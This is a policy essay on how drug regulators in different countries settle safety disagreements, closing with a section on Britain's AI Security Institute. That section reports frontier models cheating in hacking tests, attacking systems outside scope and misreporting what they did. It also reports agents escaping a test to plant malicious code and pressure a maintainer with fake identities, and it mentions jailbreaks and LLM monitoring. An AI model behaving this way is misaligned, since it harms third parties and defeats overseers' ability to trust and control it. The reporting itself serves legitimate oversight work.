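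In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, though the true increase could have been anywhere from 3% to 98%. Pouwels and Van Grootheest found in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* that the EMA made a decision that encouraged doctors to combine the drug with insulin, just as the FDA was trying to restrict the combination. The regulators' reactions that year therefore do not fit the idea that European regulators are more cautious than American ones.

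Two more studies appeared on 28 June 2010. One updated the pooled analysis, and the other compared elderly Americans taking rosiglitazone with those taking pioglitazone, a similar drug. The second study found more strokes, heart failure and deaths on rosiglitazone but no clear excess of heart attacks. Both studies were public, and the EMA began a new review in July.

American experts were split over Avandia. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) reported that an advisory panel divided into three nearly equal groups in July. Ten members would have kept the drug on sale with the existing label or an updated one, ten wanted further limits on its use, and most of the rest wanted it withdrawn. Inside the FDA, the office that reviews new drugs and the one that monitors them after sale gave opposing recommendations, according to Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision*. *BMJ Recommends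 Pulling Avandia* reported that the British regulator, the MHRA, had already concluded that the drug "no longer has a place on the UK market" and told the EMA so.

On 23 September 2010 the EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it on sale under severe restrictions. Reuters' *EU pulls plug on Glaxo's Avandia, FDA restricts* (2010) described their statements as separate but coordinated, and reported that the agencies agreed about the risks. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, told the Associated Press that the agencies had also shared data during their reviews (Medical Xpress, 2010).

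Under the American restrictions, new patients could get the drug only if other medicines had failed to control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone for medical reasons, according to BioCentury's *U.S. restrictions, EU suspension for Avandia*. The Hospitalist reported that about 600,000 Americans were taking rosiglitazone. They could continue if they acknowledged the possible risk to their hearts.

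Officials explained this split by pointing to their different powers and starting points. WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010) quoted Eichler's explanation that Europe "already had a very restricted indication for this drug". FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg cited her agency's unusual power to restrict access to a medicine. Different data cannot explain the split, and nobody suggested that American and European diabetics differed biologically. The alternatives were also similar, since pioglitazone was on sale in both places.

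This explanation accounts convincingly for the route each agency took. The FDA could still tighten its rules. The European Medicines Agency (2010) had already imposed limits, including extra ones for patients with heart disease caused by poor blood supply, and could find no further measure that would reduce the danger.

After September 2010 the American rules on rosiglitazone were stricter than the European ones had been before the EMA suspended the drug. The FDA evidently still believed it was worth its risks for a small group of patients with no other options. Europe must have had such patients too, but the EMA said it would lift the suspension only if the company produced convincing data identifying a group that benefited. The agencies agreed that the drug looked dangerous and disagreed about whether these patients should have access to it while the evidence was incomplete. Janet Woodcock,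 who made the American decision, had described that evidence as "not robust or consistent" in a memorandum quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*.

The FDA also halted TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, and sought better evidence by ordering GlaxoSmithKline to have independent scientists recheck the results of an earlier trial, RECORD (NEJM, 2010). Researchers at Duke University did the recheck and did not find a higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. The FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift most of its restrictions, and it ended the remaining special programme in December 2015.

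The EU never lifted its suspension, though not necessarily because European scientists reviewed the new results and rejected them. The company had to make the case for a return, and it had little commercial reason to do so after sales had collapsed and doctors had switched to other drugs. A temporary difference in caution therefore had a lasting effect on what doctors could prescribe. According to Bhasale's thesis, rosiglitazone was still on the Canadian market at the end of 2016 and left the Australian market in 2019.

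### Acetaminophen and autism

Acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Europe and known to many Americans as Tylenol) is one of the few painkillers that doctors recommend in pregnancy. On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump advised pregnant women not to take it, citing a risk of autism in their children. The same day, the FDA announced that it had begun the process of changing the drug's label and wrote to doctors. In its letter, the FDA was more careful than Trump, describing an association between the drug and autism but acknowledging that studies had not established that one caused the other.

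The EMA responded the next day that no new evidence required a change to its advice, according to Malay Mail's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms safety of paracetamol during pregnancy amid US controversy* (2025). The MHRA also kept its advice. Its chief safety officer, Alison Cave, warned that untreated pain and fever also carry risks, in a statement published in North Cheshire and Mersey NHS's *Use of paracetamol in pregnancy* (2025). A WHO spokesman called the evidence "inconsistent" and said later research had not confirmed the studies that suggested a link (Dawn, 2025).

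The main scientific difficulty is separating any effect of acetaminophen on autism from other causes. The fever or infection that a woman takes it for might itself affect the baby's development, and parents also pass on genes that influence the chance of autism. Comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another can reduce this problem, since they share many genes and usually a home. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) did this with records of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children. Among all the children, the rate of autism was about 5% higher in those exposed to acetaminophen, but the difference disappeared in the comparison of siblings.

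Sibling studies draw evidence only from families in which the mother's use of the drug changed between pregnancies. They can also miss a real effect if records don't show who took the drug, since anyone can buy it without a prescription. Supporters of the FDA's move could also cite an August 2025 review of 46 studies, which concluded that most of the better ones pointed towards a link with autism or other developmental disorders.

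All of this was public, so a lack of data does not explain why the agencies disagreed. American and European women are not known to react differently to the drug, and they have the same alternatives, which are worse. Ibuprofen, for example, can harm the foetus later in pregnancy. A greater aversion to risk could in principle explain a mild American warning, but avoiding acetaminophen is also risky because a woman may leave a high fever untreated.

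The remaining explanation is politics, and the evidence for it is stronger here than in most disputes between regulators. In April 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to identify the cause of autism by September. The president then announced the supposed danger himself, in terms that the FDA's letter did not support. Kennedy later acknowledged that there was no proven causal link, according to *Yet Another Study Finds No Causal Link Between Tylenol & Autism* (Geigner, 2026), an openly hostile account. This suggests that politicians chose the date and the message, though it does not show what the FDA's scientists would have recommended if left alone.

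Research since then has favoured the European position. The European Medicines Agency updated its statement on 20 January 2026, after a systematic review found no evidence that recommended doses raise the risk of autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. In June, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported on another reassuring study that compared siblings. By October, a further review had found that the apparent risks shrink when weaker studies are excluded, as *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) described.

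The two agencies' practical advice differed less than the headlines suggested. The EMA had reviewed studies of children's development in 2019, and European labels already described the results as inconclusive and recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. In its letter, the FDA asked doctors to consider limiting use for minor fevers and accepted that the decision belonged to doctors and parents. A pregnant woman who heard only the president would have had a very different idea of the danger.

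### Failure of sharing or national choice

The argument against divergence is that a drug's effect on the liver does not change from one country to the next. If two countries have similar patients and treatments, and one bans a drug that the other sells freely, at least one of them is probably making a mistake. Delay harms patients in the slower country. In 2005 Britain withdrew the painkiller dextropropoxyphene, which can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. The United States and Canada followed in 2010 and Australia in 2012, though the drug then returned to the Australian market for a while.

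Poor countries are most at risk when regulators reach different decisions. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 63 of their 462 products had been withdrawn somewhere in Africa, compared with 309 in Europe. Some of the difference must come from drugs that were never sold in Africa. But WHO had found that only 4% of African countries had at least moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Where a government lacks the staff to review a foreign warning, a drug can stay on sale without anyone having decided to keep it. Onakpoya and colleagues therefore want closer coordination between regulators and universal guidelines for deciding when to withdraw a medicine.

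Defenders of national choice reply that the exchange has a different purpose. Dal Pan wrote that regulators share information so that each can understand the reasons for the others' decisions, and that "transparency, rather than harmonized outcome, is the primary goal". On this view, the calls and confidential files worked as intended with rosiglitazone, because each agency knew what the other knew and planned to do, and neither had to pretend that uncertain evidence supported only one decision.

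Because national regulators make their own decisions, a political announcement in Washington about acetaminophen did not change the labels in European pharmacies, and women in Europe got a second opinion within a day. Different decisions can also produce evidence, as Japan's suspension of clioquinol did for countries that still sold the drug.

The argument for national choice is the stronger one where regulators have examined the same evidence and can explain why they differ. Countries could adopt common standards for judging whether a drug causes a harm and still decide separately what to do about it, because that decision depends on local patients and treatments. Such standards would not have settled the rosiglitazone dispute, but they would have made it harder to present a weak association with autism as a serious danger.

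A country's right to decide for itself justifies a different decision much better than it justifies silence. Bhasale's thesis followed 173 new drugs that Australia approved from 2010 to 2016. The regulators of Australia, Canada, the UK and the US issued advisories on 73 safety concerns about these drugs, but Australia's regulator, the TGA, warned about only a fifth of them. Neither the seriousness of the harm nor the type of drug clearly explained which ones it left out. The TGA may have had good reasons, and it may have dealt with some of the risks by changing labels. But an Australian doctor who finds an American warning and no Australian one cannot tell whether the TGA disagreed with the FDA or never looked into the risk.

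## How disagreements between countries have been settled

An EU regulator that wants to ban a drug must tell any other member states that allow it. This starts a joint assessment that can overrule the regulator. Nothing similar exists outside the EU, where countries have usually gone on disagreeing until one of them changed its mind or the company stopped selling the drug.

### Diane-35 and the EU's urgent procedure

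Bayer's acne drug Diane-35 contains two hormones, cyproterone acetate and ethinylestradiol, and also prevents pregnancy. French doctors often prescribed it as a contraceptive, although France had authorised it only for acne. Like other pills of its kind, it raises the risk of blood clots. In January 2013 the French regulator, ANSM, announced that it would suspend Diane-35 and its generic copies within three months. ANSM attributed four deaths over about 25 years to clots in women taking these drugs. At the time, Diane-35 was authorised in 135 countries, according to a European Medicines Agency assessment report.

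The French plan set off what EU law calls an urgent Union procedure. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* on the subject, the procedure now starts automatically when safety data lead a member state or the European Commission to consider suspending or revoking an authorisation, banning supply or refusing a renewal. It also starts if a company tells a regulator that it is withdrawing a medicine for safety reasons. Companies cannot start it themselves. If only one member state has authorised the medicine, that state deals with the problem alone.

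The regulator notifies the EMA, the Commission and every other member state of the danger and the action it is considering, and the EMA publishes the notification. A country that thinks it cannot wait may suspend the medicine on its own territory in the meantime, but it must give the others its reasons by the next working day. France asked for the assessment on 4 February.

The EMA then publishes a list of questions, and anyone, including companies, doctors and patients, has up to 20 days to send in evidence. PRAC, the agency's safety committee, has 60 days to assess the evidence and adopt a recommendation. The members leading the assessment circulate a first report on day 20, their colleagues comment by day 35, and a revised report follows on day 45. The committee can recommend anything from no action to revocation. It can adopt a recommendation by majority, but members who disagree have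 their reasons attached.

PRAC finished its review of Diane-35 in mid-May and decided against a ban. It put the risk of clots in the veins at 1.5 to 2 times that of older contraceptive pills containing levonorgestrel. It still considered the drug worthwhile for some women, mainly those whose moderate or severe acne came from sensitivity to male hormones and had not responded to creams or antibiotics. Agence Europe's *EMA says Diane 35 benefits outweigh risks* (2013) reported that the French regulator, ANSM, suspended the drug on 21 May despite the committee's advice.

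The next stage depends on who authorised the products under review. If at least one has an EU-wide authorisation, PRAC's recommendation goes to the EMA's human medicines committee and then to the Commission. If national regulators authorised all of them, as with Diane-35, it goes to a coordination group in which each member state has one vote. The committee and the coordination group each have 30 days to reach a position. If the coordination group is unanimous, the member states carry out its position on an agreed timetable. If not, the Commission turns the majority's position into a binding decision.

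The group backed PRAC by 26 votes to 1 on 29 May, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Benefits of Diane 35 and its generics outweigh risks* (2013). The lone opponent was presumably France. Because the vote was not unanimous, the matter went to the Commission. Member states would have 30 days to comply with the Commission's decision, according to Bayer, quoted in AFP's *Acne pill benefits outweigh blood clot risk* (2013). The Commission decided in late July, less than six months after the French request. France had to lift its suspension, and Diane-35 was back in French pharmacies early in 2014.

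France lost the vote, but its concerns led to tighter rules for co-cyprindiol across Europe. Doctors had to reserve the drug for women who had tried other acne treatments, and could no longer prescribe it with another hormonal contraceptive. Britain, then an EU member, had opened its own review in January because of the French concerns. MHRA's *Cyproterone acetate with ethinylestradiol (co-cyprindiol)* (2013) announced "important changes" to the information for prescribers and women, even though British doctors were already supposed to use the drug only as a second choice.

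France also kept some control over how many women took such drugs, because EU law could make it allow a medicine on the market but could not make French social security pay for it. In the same months, France was ending public reimbursement of newer contraceptive pills because of their clot risk.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine

A similar limit appeared in 2021 with the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccine had an EU-wide authorisation, but each government ran its own vaccination programme and could choose not to use it without changing that authorisation.

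Austria stopped using one batch on 7 March after a vaccinated nurse died of a clotting disorder. Denmark, Norway and Iceland paused all use of the vaccine on 11 March, and Ireland and the Netherlands did so on 14 March. Germany followed the next day. Its vaccine regulator had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. France, Italy and Spain paused within hours of Germany. The head of Italy's medicines agency, Nicola Magrini, called his country's choice "political" and said it had followed the decisions of Germany and other countries. Belgium kept using the vaccine, and so did Britain, which had already given about 11 million doses.

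On 18 March the EMA announced PRAC's conclusion that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The committee found no increase in clots overall but could not rule out a link to rare clots accompanied by a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. It considered 25 such cases among about 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and the European Economic Area. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day.

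The countries resumed the vaccine for different age groups. France limited it to people aged 55 and over, and Finland and Sweden soon set a minimum age of 65. At the end of March, Germany set its minimum at 60. Until early that month, German advisers had recommended the vaccine only for people under 65, because the trials had included few older volunteers. On 7 April, the EMA listed the rare clots as a possible side effect but set no age limit. Italy and Spain then set a minimum age of 60 and Belgium 56, while Britain offered people under 30 a different vaccine. A week later, Denmark dropped the vaccine from its national programme.

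The EMA's figures, published on 23 April, show why one limit would have suited some countries badly. At a low rate of infection, giving the vaccine to 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent about four hospital stays over four months and cause about two cases of the rare clots. Among 100,000 people aged 80 or over, it would prevent about 150 hospital stays and cause fewer than one case. At higher rates of infection, the vaccine was clearly worthwhile for the young too. Denmark's decision was reasonable because it had few infections and enough of other vaccines to protect its population with little delay, but it would have been foolish for a country in the middle of a severe wave with no other vaccine to offer.

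The pauses are harder to defend than the age limits. The German figures justified an urgent investigation, but the governments that stopped on 15 March knew that the EMA would report in three days. A YouGov poll taken soon afterwards found that 55% of Germans and 61% of French people thought the vaccine unsafe, far more than a few weeks earlier. The EMA's opinion led governments to resume vaccinations within a day, but it could not restore public confidence in the vaccine.

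Countries never agreed on the right age limit for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Governments bought more of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and no longer needed AstraZeneca's. The company gave up its EU authorisation in 2024 for lack of demand.

### Ixchiq

Valneva's Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, which causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA approved it in November 2023 and the EU in June 2024. Both relied on evidence that the vaccine triggered antibodies, since no trial had directly shown that it prevented the disease.

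In spring 2025, regulators received reports of older people who had fallen seriously ill after receiving the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, some of them on the French island of La Réunion during an outbreak. At first, the regulators took similar steps at about the same time. The EMA told doctors on 7 May to stop vaccinating people aged 65 and over while it investigated, and two days later the American authorities recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. Britain adopted the European age limit in June, according to the MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2025).

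Because Ixchiq had only an EU-wide authorisation, the Commission used a referral for such products. This referral goes from PRAC to the human medicines committee and then to the Commission, without involving the national coordination group. The review found 28 serious cases, three of them fatal. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Ixchiq* (2025), the medicines committee agreed on 24 July to lift the age restriction because older people are also most at risk from chikungunya. Doctors were to give the vaccine, at any age, only where there was a significant risk of infection.

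The FDA had also counted 28 serious cases by mid-July, and on 6 August it too lifted its pause and tightened the label. A search of the American vaccine database then turned up four more serious reports, all from abroad, and on 22 August the FDA suspended the licence. Three of the reports concerned people aged 70 or over. The fourth concerned a 55-year-old man with symptoms that suggested meningitis or encephalitis, who was recovering. Vinayak Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, explained the suspension in a memorandum, *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. He treated the 55-year-old's case as further proof that the reaction could strike adults of any age and was hard to predict.

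One middle-aged patient is weak grounds for reversing a two-week-old decision. Prasad's stronger argument compared the hospital stays the vaccine would prevent with the serious reactions it would cause, for travellers to an outbreak like the one on La Réunion. The first two columns of figures below are the FDA's. The last is the number of serious cases in the memorandum divided by the estimated doses given to each age group. All figures are per 100,000 vaccinated people.

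| Traveller | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions, FDA's assumption | Serious cases actually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12–64, up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 12–64, 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 65+, up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| Aged 65+, 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

Under the FDA's assumptions, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. Based on the reported cases, it still looks like a bad choice for a short trip but a reasonable one for a six-month stay. Doctors fail to report many reactions, so the last column is probably too low. But if the FDA's assumption for younger people is right, fewer than one in twenty serious reactions had been reported to the database. That assumption also implies that the vaccine is more dangerous for the young than for the old, the reverse of the pattern in the reports. The FDA's benefit figures, however, assume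 that the vaccine is 97% effective, which nobody had measured.

Two careful regulators could therefore have read this evidence differently. The dispute in the United States ended before anyone had to resolve it. In January 2026 the FDA blocked further trials there while it investigated the illness of a younger adult abroad who had received Ixchiq and two other vaccines at the same time. In response, Valneva withdrew its applications to license the vaccine and to run trials (Valneva, 2026). The company accepted that Ixchiq could plausibly have caused the illness but said nobody had established this.

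The FDA formally revoked the licence on 29 January in its letter *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026), which also released Valneva from the studies it was obliged to do for the agency. One was a randomised trial that would have looked for severe reactions in at least 10,000 vaccinated people, evidence that both sides lacked. Valneva said it still planned to carry out its follow-up studies, subject to talks with other regulators, but the FDA can no longer require them. Rosiglitazone's suspension in Europe had become permanent in a similar way.

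The regulators that kept Ixchiq have since grown more cautious. In February the MHRA (2026) limited it to adults under 60 without conditions such as heart disease or diabetes. In June the EMA's medicines committee recommended restricting it to people at high risk of infection (European Medicines Agency, *Ixchiq*, 2026). That is close to the label the FDA approved and then abandoned in August 2025.

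Britain went further in October and ended the vaccine's authorisation. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) explained that its benefits for British travellers no longer outweighed its risks, and added that they could have another chikungunya vaccine instead. Valneva (2026) disagreed in its announcement of 7 October but chose not to appeal, because it sold so little in Britain. The company reported that the vaccine kept its authorisations in the EU, Canada and Brazil. By then, a Brazilian pilot programme had vaccinated more than 61,000 adults under 60 without revealing a new safety problem. People who live with the virus all year have more to gain from a vaccine than tourists do, so Britain and Brazil may both be right.

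### Benfluorex

The French company Servier began selling benfluorex in France in 1976 under the name Mediator, marketing it as a treatment for overweight people with diabetes or high blood fats. Many doctors prescribed it simply for weight loss. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from the slimming drug fenfluramine. Fenfluramine left the market worldwide in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves, which gave anyone who knew the chemistry a reason to suspect benfluorex too.

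Italian officials raised concerns about benfluorex with a European working group on drug safety in 1998. A cardiologist in Marseille reported a patient with heart valve damage in 1999, and Spanish doctors published another case in 2003. Servier, the manufacturer, stopped selling the drug in Spain that year and in Italy soon afterwards, calling both decisions commercial. French regulators therefore had no foreign ban to respond to, and the drug had a different brand name in each country. About 300,000 French people were still taking it in 2009.

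Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, forced a decision on benfluorex. She and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had an unexplained leak in a heart valve with 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause. Of the 27, 19 had taken the drug, against 3 of the 54. A study of the French health insurer's records on about a million diabetics then found that users were roughly three times as likely as others to go to hospital with a leaking valve. France suspended the drug in November 2009, and the EMA recommended its withdrawal throughout the EU a few weeks later.

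France's inspectorate of social affairs (IGAS) concluded in a January 2011 report that the regulator could and should have withdrawn benfluorex in 1999, ten years before it did. The inspectors blamed Servier first, for hiding how closely the drug resembled its banned relatives. They also said the regulator was too close to the industry and gave the company the benefit of every doubt. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and the regulator of manslaughter through negligence.

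Estimates of the deaths differ because nobody examined every patient. Researchers extrapolated from the extra hospital stays and deaths among diabetics on the drug to everyone who had used it since 1976, about five million people. In 2010, the epidemiologist Catherine Hill estimated about 500 deaths. In 2012, Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik estimated about 1,300. Experts who later advised the French courts estimated as many as 2,100, including deaths still to come. These figures cover all 33 years of sales. The number of people who died because France kept selling the drug after sales ended in Spain is unknown, but it must be smaller.

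When Italy raised its concern about benfluorex, European regulators already had the power to refer a drug for a common decision, but none used it for benfluorex until France had acted. The EU responded to the scandal by making the urgent procedure start automatically in more situations and by requiring companies to state whether safety was a reason for ending sales. A company could still avoid triggering the procedure by calling a safety withdrawal a commercial one, at least until a regulator looked at the data and started it.

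### Borrowing another regulator's assessment

Most regulators have no binding procedure for settling disagreements with each other, and too few staff to assess every drug from scratch. Many practise reliance, which means giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment in their own decisions. WHO stressed in its 2021 guidance that a regulator remains responsible for the decisions it makes this way. Even well-staffed agencies practise reliance. Since January 2024, Britain's MHRA has offered companies a faster route to authorisation if one of seven trusted regulators, including the FDA, the EMA and the PMDA, has already approved the medicine.

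A regulator that relies on the EMA is still free to reject its conclusion, whereas France had to accept it for Diane-35. It also chooses which regulator to rely on, and that choice can decide the outcome. In late August 2025, a small country that followed the EMA would have been offering Ixchiq to 70-year-olds at high risk of chikungunya, while a neighbour that followed the FDA would have taken it off the market, even though both could have cited expert assessments of nearly the same cases.

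Reliance can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If ten countries restrict a drug on the basis of one American review, their decisions all reflect a single assessment, and a mistake in it will affect all ten. This was partly true of the pauses of 15 March 2021, since Italy's agency was responding more to its neighbours' decisions than to its own findings. A relying regulator can guard against this by publishing whose assessment it used and what it checked for itself. It also has to notice when the other agency revises its assessment, because that agency has no obligation to tell everyone who used it.

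### Why the procedure stops at Europe's borders

The vote on Diane-35 mattered because France had agreed long before to obey the result. EU countries share a body of medicines law, and a court in Luxembourg can rule against, and eventually fine, a government that breaks it. Bayer could also have relied on the Commission's decision in a French court. Without these means of enforcement, a committee's scientific opinion would have had little effect on ANSM, which had suspended the drug after reading one.

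The design of the procedure helped too. Planning a suspension was enough to start the assessment, so France could not keep the dispute to itself. Each stage had a deadline, which stopped France from dragging the matter out. In the meantime, it could protect its own patients if it thought the danger was urgent. Because 27 countries voted, no single government could block the result or impose one on a rival. Losing a vote by 26 to 1 is also easier to explain at home than giving in to a neighbour.

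The FDA, the EMA and the PMDA have none of this in common. No court has authority over all three. American law gives American officials the power to withdraw a drug, and a company can challenge them before American judges, who would look for evidence of danger under American law rather than the result of a joint vote. Congress would have to change the law to make such a vote binding. The EMA and the PMDA could not commit to following the vote either, because they only advise the Commission and the Japanese health minister. With three members, any split would also mean two overruling the third. Under such a system, if Japan had sided with Europe in 2010, the United States would have had to ban Avandia.

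Large regulators also have less to gain from a binding vote. They have their own reviewers and receive reports from around the world, so it would mostly take away their freedom to disagree.

Regulators have accepted binding commitments on narrower questions than how a drug should be used. Since 2017, under a trade agreement, the FDA and EU regulators have recognised each other's inspections of drug factories, and the EU has a similar arrangement with Japan. The answer to whether a factory keeps its equipment sterile is much the same in different countries, whereas the right use of a drug depends on the patients and the alternative treatments available. Even so, the US-EU agreement took almost twenty years to put into practice, and either side may still send its own inspectors.

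The three agencies could adopt all but the last stage of the European procedure. A regulator planning to suspend a drug would notify the others by the next working day, all three would work from the same questions and evidence for 60 days, and any that still disagreed would publish its reasons. The Pharmacovigilance Cluster already does some of this in private, but without deadlines or published dissents. Under this scheme, the FDA would have had to explain its assumed rate of 485 reactions per 100,000 to colleagues who had just reviewed Ixchiq and kept it on the market, though the outcome for the vaccine in America would have been the same.

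## What happens now when one country finds danger in another's AI model

American companies build most of the models that governments want to test, so a tester in any other country usually has to ask a foreign company for them. Britain's AISI has done this since 2023. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI's handling of its findings is therefore a good guide to present practice.

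Testers don't need permission from the developer or its government to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute has published results on two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that their hacking abilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American testing centre, CAISI, has also assessed GLM-5.2.

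### How AISI gets closed models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. AISI has not asked for the power to set rules either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it posted on 12 October 2026, describes its role as contributing expertise to standards that the industry develops with it.

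For hacking tests, companies that cooperate with AISI let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what the model could do without them. Some of AISI's findings therefore concern a version of the model that the public cannot use.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, gives two reasons for a government to test AI models. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. That sensitivity also limits what the institute can share, since a full account of a test involving biological weapons, for example, could reveal some of the knowledge.

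### Whom AISI tells

AISI works with the developer to fix what it finds. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the aim is to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". One measure of progress is how long AISI's testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards in general. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. The figure doesn't separate AISI's contribution from the companies' own work.

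AISI does not appear to have published the detailed terms on which companies give it unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may ask it to delay a finding or leave something out. A company that disliked a finding could also withhold its next model, though there is no public evidence that any has done so for that reason.

Within Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its research with senior policymakers, an aim it calls "state awareness". In April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The finding quickly helped prompt a letter from two ministers to British business leaders on 15 April. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis,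 2026), warned that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that previously only rare experts could find. AISI also published its evaluation, so companies elsewhere could read the evidence, but their own governments had to decide whether to draw attention to it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes combined results from many models. Its first such assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers two years of tests and is meant to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding. This is useful for planning, but a government needs more specific findings to know whether a particular product is dangerous.

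### Five American models that cheated

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding of this kind in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers three models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model had to hack into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The rules limited what it could attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

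To find the cheating, AISI had another AI model read the record of each run. AISI staff checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand and adjusted it to reduce false alarms. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, AISI treats the results as minimum figures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives each model's cheating rate over 475 runs, which can be used to calculate the approximate number of runs with cheating.

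| Model | Company | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

That is about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that how each company trains its models matters more.

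Some models searched the internet for the answer. Others attacked machines that were not part of the task, or probed the test software for leaks of the solution. In one evaluation, AISI had set up the task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

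When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, their answers also did not reliably disclose it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out. A business that uses one of these models therefore cannot rely on asking it whether it followed the rules.

Because AISI named the models, a government or company anywhere could take precautions with the ones it used. The post doesn't mention any warning to foreign governments before publication. An earlier warning would probably have made little difference, because other researchers had already documented such cheating and CAISI had searched the records of its own past tests and found it there. The post also left out nothing obvious that a foreign official would have needed. A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would be much harder to publish this way.

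### The agents that left the test

AISI soon had something more urgent to report. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been giving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, another hacking challenge, and had let them use the internet to download tools.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that AI agents directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of their 43 runs, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of their 35. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve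 it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI ended the runs within about an hour of the alert. Before telling the public in August, it notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It was investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

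Telling GitHub and its users first made sense, because they could check their systems for malicious code. The report names no foreign government among those AISI informed, although AISI may have told some privately. The incident is an imperfect guide to how AISI would handle an ordinary test result, because AISI was partly disclosing its own mistake. It had left the internet connection open without anything designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

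### What Britain and the United States have agreed

A country that finds danger in an American model would most obviously tell the US government, through CAISI. The centre has changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the official page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it. AISI used the new name in October. The change fits President Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). NIST still lists some of the centre's work under the older initials.

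Like AISI, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified tests for dangers to national security, concentrating on risks that it can demonstrate, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden vulnerabilities in the systems of America's adversaries. NIST names the American departments and intelligence agencies that CAISI coordinates with, but does not list warning other governments about American models among CAISI's duties. Its international duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An official with that duty might hesitate to send Britain evidence that could lead it to restrict an American product.

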